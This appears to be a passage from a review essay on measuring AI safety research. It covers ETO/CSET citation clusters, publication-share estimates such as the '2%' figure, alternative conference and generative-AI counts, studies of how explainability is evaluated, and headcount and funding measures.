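Probasco and Schoeberl used clusters to find research that an organisation might have overlooked. Papers by authors at the US Department of Defense and affiliated institutions appeared in 34,387 of the 85,643 clusters. To shorten the list, they kept only clusters where a department paper was central or among the most cited, and where papers in other clusters cited the department's work. Most papers in the cluster also had to be about AI, and papers in other clusters had to cite the cluster at a high rate, which left 17 clusters.

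Six people with experience of military AI received the list a week before a group discussion. The cluster on forged images and ways to detect them surprised the group, who knew little of this research and thought it could matter for disinformation, clandestine operations and attacks on AI systems. They also noticed that eight of the clusters concerned robots or navigation, and that progress in these areas could combine to improve military drones.

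When the experts asked why large language models were missing, Probasco and Schoeberl explained that papers come out later than discoveries, that clusters appear later still, and that their selection criteria had left this research out. The criteria may have mattered more than the delay, because a cluster on language models could qualify only if it contained a prominent paper from the Defense Department, however fast the field was growing.

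Probasco and Schoeberl therefore warned that a cluster's presence on the list, or its absence, proves little. They thought the majority rule had favoured basic research. The experts learned nothing from a cluster on deep neural networks because it was too general, and participants with large professional networks had less use for the method. The key phrases attached to each cluster were only shorthand, so people had to read titles and abstracts to understand it. (ETO has since added titles and summaries written by a language model.) The workshop had no comparison group, so it can't show whether six experts with an ordinary reading list would have done worse.

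### Do clusters match real subjects?

A stable clustering method can still divide research in ways that specialists would not recognise. One test uses review articles, whose authors choose references on a coherent topic. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that only 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. With more than 100,000 clusters, chance alone would produce a figure near zero, so the clusters clearly reflect topics to some extent. But a single cluster would leave out most of the work that a reviewer considered relevant to a subject.

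Clusters represent some subjects less well than others. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024), in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, studied 2.9 million biomedical papers that the US National Library of Medicine had indexed by subject. For each of about 10,000 subjects, they selected the fewest clusters that covered a given share of its papers, then measured purity, the share of papers in those clusters that were about the subject. For example, if a subject has 1,000 papers, and two clusters with 800 papers in total contain 500 of the subject's papers, the clusters cover half of the subject with a purity of 500/800, or 62.5%.

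Diseases, anatomy, organisms and psychology did best. Natural science fields, places, information science, and health care and occupations did worst. The ranking was the same whether the links came from citations or from text, which suggests that ETO's switch to a mixture of the two won't remove the bias. Citations tended to do better than text for diseases, organisms and small clusters.

This is partly because a paper usually has several topics but belongs to only one cluster. Bascur and colleagues cite an earlier study by Held and Velden, who looked for the field of invasive biology and found clusters about particular organisms. AI safety could split up in a similar way. ETO defines AI safety by its purpose, so a paper on safe robot learning is about both safety and robots, and its citations may well tie it to other work on robots. Biomedical results may not carry over to computer science,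 but CSET found a similar pattern in 18 clusters on trustworthy AI. Explainability was becoming a distinct research area, while authors in many areas used reliability as a measure of performance.

As a possible remedy, Bascur, Costas and Verberne (*Use of diverse data sources to control which topics emerge*, 2024) explore building the network from other kinds of data so that users can influence which topics form clusters. A map designed around safety might group safe robot learning with other safety work but split robotics across several clusters.

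Clusters remain useful because they bring together related papers that use different words. Toner and Acharya could find a cluster when as few as 5% of its papers contained a keyword, and could then read the rest. Citations can also separate papers that a keyword search would mix together, such as those on "transparency" in machine learning and in optics, and they can connect work across languages. When Toner and Acharya repeated some of their searches with Chinese translations of the keywords, they found no additional clusters. They inferred that Chinese researchers either published on these topics in English or cited enough English-language work for their papers to fall in the same clusters.

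## Whether publication counts measure effort on AI safety

ETO published its best-known figures on AI safety in two blog posts, *The state of global AI safety research* in April 2024 and *Still a drop in the bucket* a year later. Neither post names an author, so credit for the figures belongs to ETO rather than to Schoeberl. The last column of the table comes from the current Research Almanac.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
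|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (implied) |
| Growth from first year to last | 315% | 312% | not given |
| Share of AI research | 2% | about 2% | about 3% (implied) |
| Articles with US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited articles with US authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Top-cited articles with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

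ETO's current page on AI safety lists 11,829 articles with US authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The same calculation from ETO's page on AI as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles, so AI safety accounts for about 3% of AI articles.

The fall in the American share probably reflects changes in the data more than changes in American research. In the 2018–2023 figures, the United States had 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The newest figures replace 2018 with 2024. According to ETO, American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the American total should have risen, but it fell to 11,829. The likely causes are ETO's October 2025 corrections to the links between papers and countries, and its removal of Web of Science.

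### From an estimate to an argument for funding

ETO shared its first results with the news site Semafor, which reported in April 2024 that AI safety "accounts for only 2% of overall AI research". ETO had called the figure an estimate in its post. Semafor explained that the definition was broad and involved judgement calls, but did not mention that a model with known errors had labelled the papers. It also noted that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety.

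Semafor reported that safety made up 5% of the AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, but only 1% of China's. The newest Almanac figures are about 4.5% and 1.5%, and they still leave out Chinese-language papers.

Some coverage misdescribed the figure. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* listed governance among the topics covered, but ETO's definition leaves out most public policy research. The article also presented the figure as a small part of "the industry's research focus", but companies write few of the papers. In the current Almanac, the ten most active companies have fewer than 1,800 safety articles between them, about 3% of the total.

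Semafor's reporter used the figure to argue for far larger public research grants, including computing power for academics, and suggested that these would achieve more than a comprehensive AI law. The reporter also gave the counterargument that 30,000 papers is a lot for such a young technology.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made a more prominent appeal for funding in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). *Science* published the final version in May 2024. They wrote that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, citing the Research Almanac and the 2022 cluster study by Toner and Acharya, who is also one of their coauthors. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

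The request that funders meet a one-third target doesn't depend on the exact percentage of publications about safety. Bengio and colleagues used the count to show that safety receives far less attention than making AI more powerful, and they justified the target by the size of the risks. Their argument would hardly change if the true share of publications were 6%. But the count can't show how far funders are from the target, because it measures papers rather than money.

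### Why other counts give higher shares

Two other counts gave much higher percentages. In the conference count made with DeepSeek V4 Flash, safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12.5%.

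| Count | Papers covered | Years | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, April 2025 | AI papers in English | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Research Almanac, current | AI papers in English | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% |
| Three conferences | Accepted papers | 2019–2024 | 585 | 1.9% |
| Three conferences, without NeurIPS | Accepted papers | 2026 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

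The conference figure looks high mainly because it covers a single recent year. Over the six years covered by the current Almanac, safety made up 1.9% of accepted conference papers. This is lower than the Almanac's 3%, as expected, since the conference count defines safety more narrowly.

Strauss and colleagues started from a much narrower set of papers. They took papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities, and kept those whose title or abstract contained terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They also collected research posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to help decide which papers were about safety and reliability, a category that included policy research and the behaviour of products already in use.

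ETO calculates safety's share of all AI research, a far larger and more varied total. In its 2026 update, ETO counted nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine alone, more than three times the number on safety. Most of the medical papers would fall outside a dataset of generative AI research from 11 institutions. So safety can make up 12.5% of what leading institutions publish on generative AI but 2% or 3% of all AI research.

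The 12.5% is slightly uncertain. Strauss and colleagues' table lists 8,261 papers as "all generative AI", and the total of 9,439 comes from adding the 1,178 safety papers to them. If the 8,261 already included the safety papers, the share would be 14.3%.

### Objections to ETO's figures

ETO counts research on fairness and explainability in the same AI safety total as research on alignment. In 2024, it searched its Map of Science for prominent, fast-growing clusters in AI safety and highlighted data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. None of these themes is mainly about keeping advanced AI under human control, which is what many people now mean by AI safety.

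*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats AI safety and AI ethics as separate bodies of research and compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences. The ethics papers deal more with injustice and existing harms, while the safety papers focus on anticipating risks from more capable systems. But concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appear in both, so any line between them will separate some closely related work.

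The broad definition is the cautious choice for arguing that safety is neglected, since a narrower one would lower the share. It is less reliable for claims about growth and national rankings. A country could rise in ETO's tables by publishing more on fairness without doing any more work on alignment.

ETO's "2%" also obscures a rise in safety's share of AI research between 2017 and 2022. The 2025 post explained the low share by noting that AI research as a whole was growing too, but safety research grew faster over those years. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, from May 2024, put the growth at 315% for safety and 121% for all AI research, so safety's share of each year's papers must have nearly doubled.

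The same post lists about 400,000 papers on computer vision and gives their share of AI research as 32%, which implies about 1.25 million AI papers. The 30,000 safety papers were therefore about 2.4% of the total. If safety research and AI research as a whole each grew at a steady rate, safety's share would have risen from about 1.6% in 2017 to 3.0% in 2022.

ETO acknowledges many of the limits. The 2025 post called its numbers "fuzzy estimates", and ETO's documentation says research is only one indicator of activity and shouldn't be used alone to judge which country is ahead.

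### Objections to counting papers at all

Other objections would apply to any count, even one with accurate labels. The people who raise them are mostly describing their own data rather than criticising CSET.

A four-page workshop paper and a two-year project by thirty people each count as one paper. Strauss and colleagues show how much this can matter. They divided credit for each generative AI paper among its authors' institutions and found that the companies wrote 30% of the papers (1,527, compared with 3,578 from the universities) but received 60% of the citations.

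ETO's citation figures partly account for differences in quality. The average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In the current data, Microsoft has 326 safety articles and the Technical University of Munich has 340, but Microsoft's average 100 citations each and Munich's average 28. But citations measure how much attention a paper received, and a quick experiment on a popular subject can be cited more than years of careful work.

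A share of papers equals a share of effort only if safety papers take as much work as other AI papers. Suppose that 2% of papers are about safety and each one represents k times as much work as another AI paper. Safety's share of the total effort is then:

0.02k / (0.02k + 0.98)

If the average safety paper takes three times as much effort as the average other AI paper, safety receives about 6% of all effort. For safety to receive a third, its papers would have to take 24.5 times as much effort on average. Differences in effort per paper could easily make the 2% wrong by a factor of two or three, but they are unlikely to make safety's share large.

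Unpublished work is a more serious problem, because nobody knows how much of it there is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that the latest safety research often appears in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong, but they left blog posts out of their dataset because these lacked useful publication details. Arb Research tried to include early-stage ideas in its review of safety work, but admitted that it mostly captured "things you can write a paper on already".

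Even research that companies make public can be hard to find. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, one of the main sources for CSET's corpus, and had to collect them from the company's website. CSET also draws on arXiv and other databases, so it may have the papers themselves. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in the Almanac, and the tenth has only 76.

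Leaving out unpublished work doesn't necessarily make safety's share too low, because companies also withhold research on making AI more powerful, often for commercial reasons. If they withheld the same proportion of that research as of safety research, the share would stay the same. Semafor noted that technology companies would describe safety as built into their ordinary work. That work is especially hard to count because it may have no separate paper or team.

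AI tools now help researchers write code and text, so a paper may take less labour than it did a few years ago. The three conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 999 in 2026, even without NeurIPS. If each paper in 2026 took half as much human work as one in 2023, total effort would have grown about fivefold while the number of papers grew about tenfold.

The effect on safety's share is harder to predict. It would be zero if AI saved the same proportion of work on every paper. But researchers can probably automate experiments that consist of prompting a language model more easily than experiments with robots. If safety papers contain more of the language-model experiments, safety's share of papers would rise faster than its share of effort. ETO's figures end in 2024, so this should affect them less than it affects the latest conference figures.

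### What reading the papers adds

A count also doesn't show whether the research tests what matters. Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner examined this question in *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* by reading papers on recommendation systems that explain their suggestions. They found five ways of evaluating the explanations: case studies, comparisons with other systems, changes to the system's settings, surveys, and tests in actual operation.

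They sorted these evaluations by purpose. A test of correctness checks whether researchers built the system to their own specification, and a test of effectiveness measures whether it works as intended in the real world. Suppose a film service tells a viewer, "We recommend this because you like thrillers." A test of correctness would check whether the model used the viewer's history of thrillers, while a test of effectiveness would measure whether the explanation helps the viewer choose a film.

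The papers strongly favoured tests of correctness. They also described explainability and interpretability in different ways, without clearly separating the two. The review covered only recommendation systems and called for further study of other areas. Still, ETO counts explainability as safety research whichever kind of test a paper contains, so its total can grow without much new evidence that explanations help people.

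Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence on a larger scale in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database by keyword and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 253 mentioned human testing or feedback in their title or abstract. They read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original set, had tested explanations on people.

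The real share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues searched for words such as "user" or "human" followed closely by "test", "evaluation" or "interview". This search would miss the common phrase "user study", as well as any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. They respond to this kind of doubt that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users.

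Both reviews suggest that most explainability papers don't show whether an explanation helps its intended users. Suh and colleagues found that, of the 128 papers that did involve people, 13 didn't report how many took part, and many used students instead of the doctors or pilots the systems were meant for. Strauss and colleagues found a similar neglect of real-world use in generative AI research, where only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

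### Headcount, funding and computing power

Counting researchers would avoid some of these problems, because a year spent on one difficult paper would still count as a year of work. But someone has to decide who works on safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated the number of full-time workers at safety organisations. When a reader questioned the figures for groups with broader aims, the author replied that he had guessed what fraction of their staff worked on safety and might have overestimated some of them.

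A headcount of dedicated organisations also misses many university researchers. In the conference count, full text was available for 954 safety papers from 2026, and only 150 of those had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the others probably came from people who would not appear on any list of AI safety staff.

Bengio and colleagues asked for a share of budgets, so funding is the natural measure for their target, but even public budgets are hard to compare. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* compared what governments had promised their AI safety institutes. France and Japan had not yet announced budgets, and the European Union had given an initial sum without saying how long it would last, so the Center assumed five years. Assuming two years would have made its estimate of the EU's annual spending two and a half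 times as high.

Government budgets also leave out what companies spend on safety. To report that spending, a company would have to separate it from the rest of its research, and it could inflate the figure by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety. The same amount of money also buys different amounts of work in different places. The salary of one engineer at a leading AI company might pay for several doctoral students.

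Measuring computing power would help show whether safety researchers can run experiments on the largest models, which paper counts and headcounts miss. Semafor argued that these researchers increasingly have to join the big companies to do so. But theory and policy research need very little computing power, and much of the computing power used in other work is hard to classify as safety or non-safety. When a company trains a model on human feedback, the same run can make the model both safer and more useful, and measuring hardware use can't separate the two.
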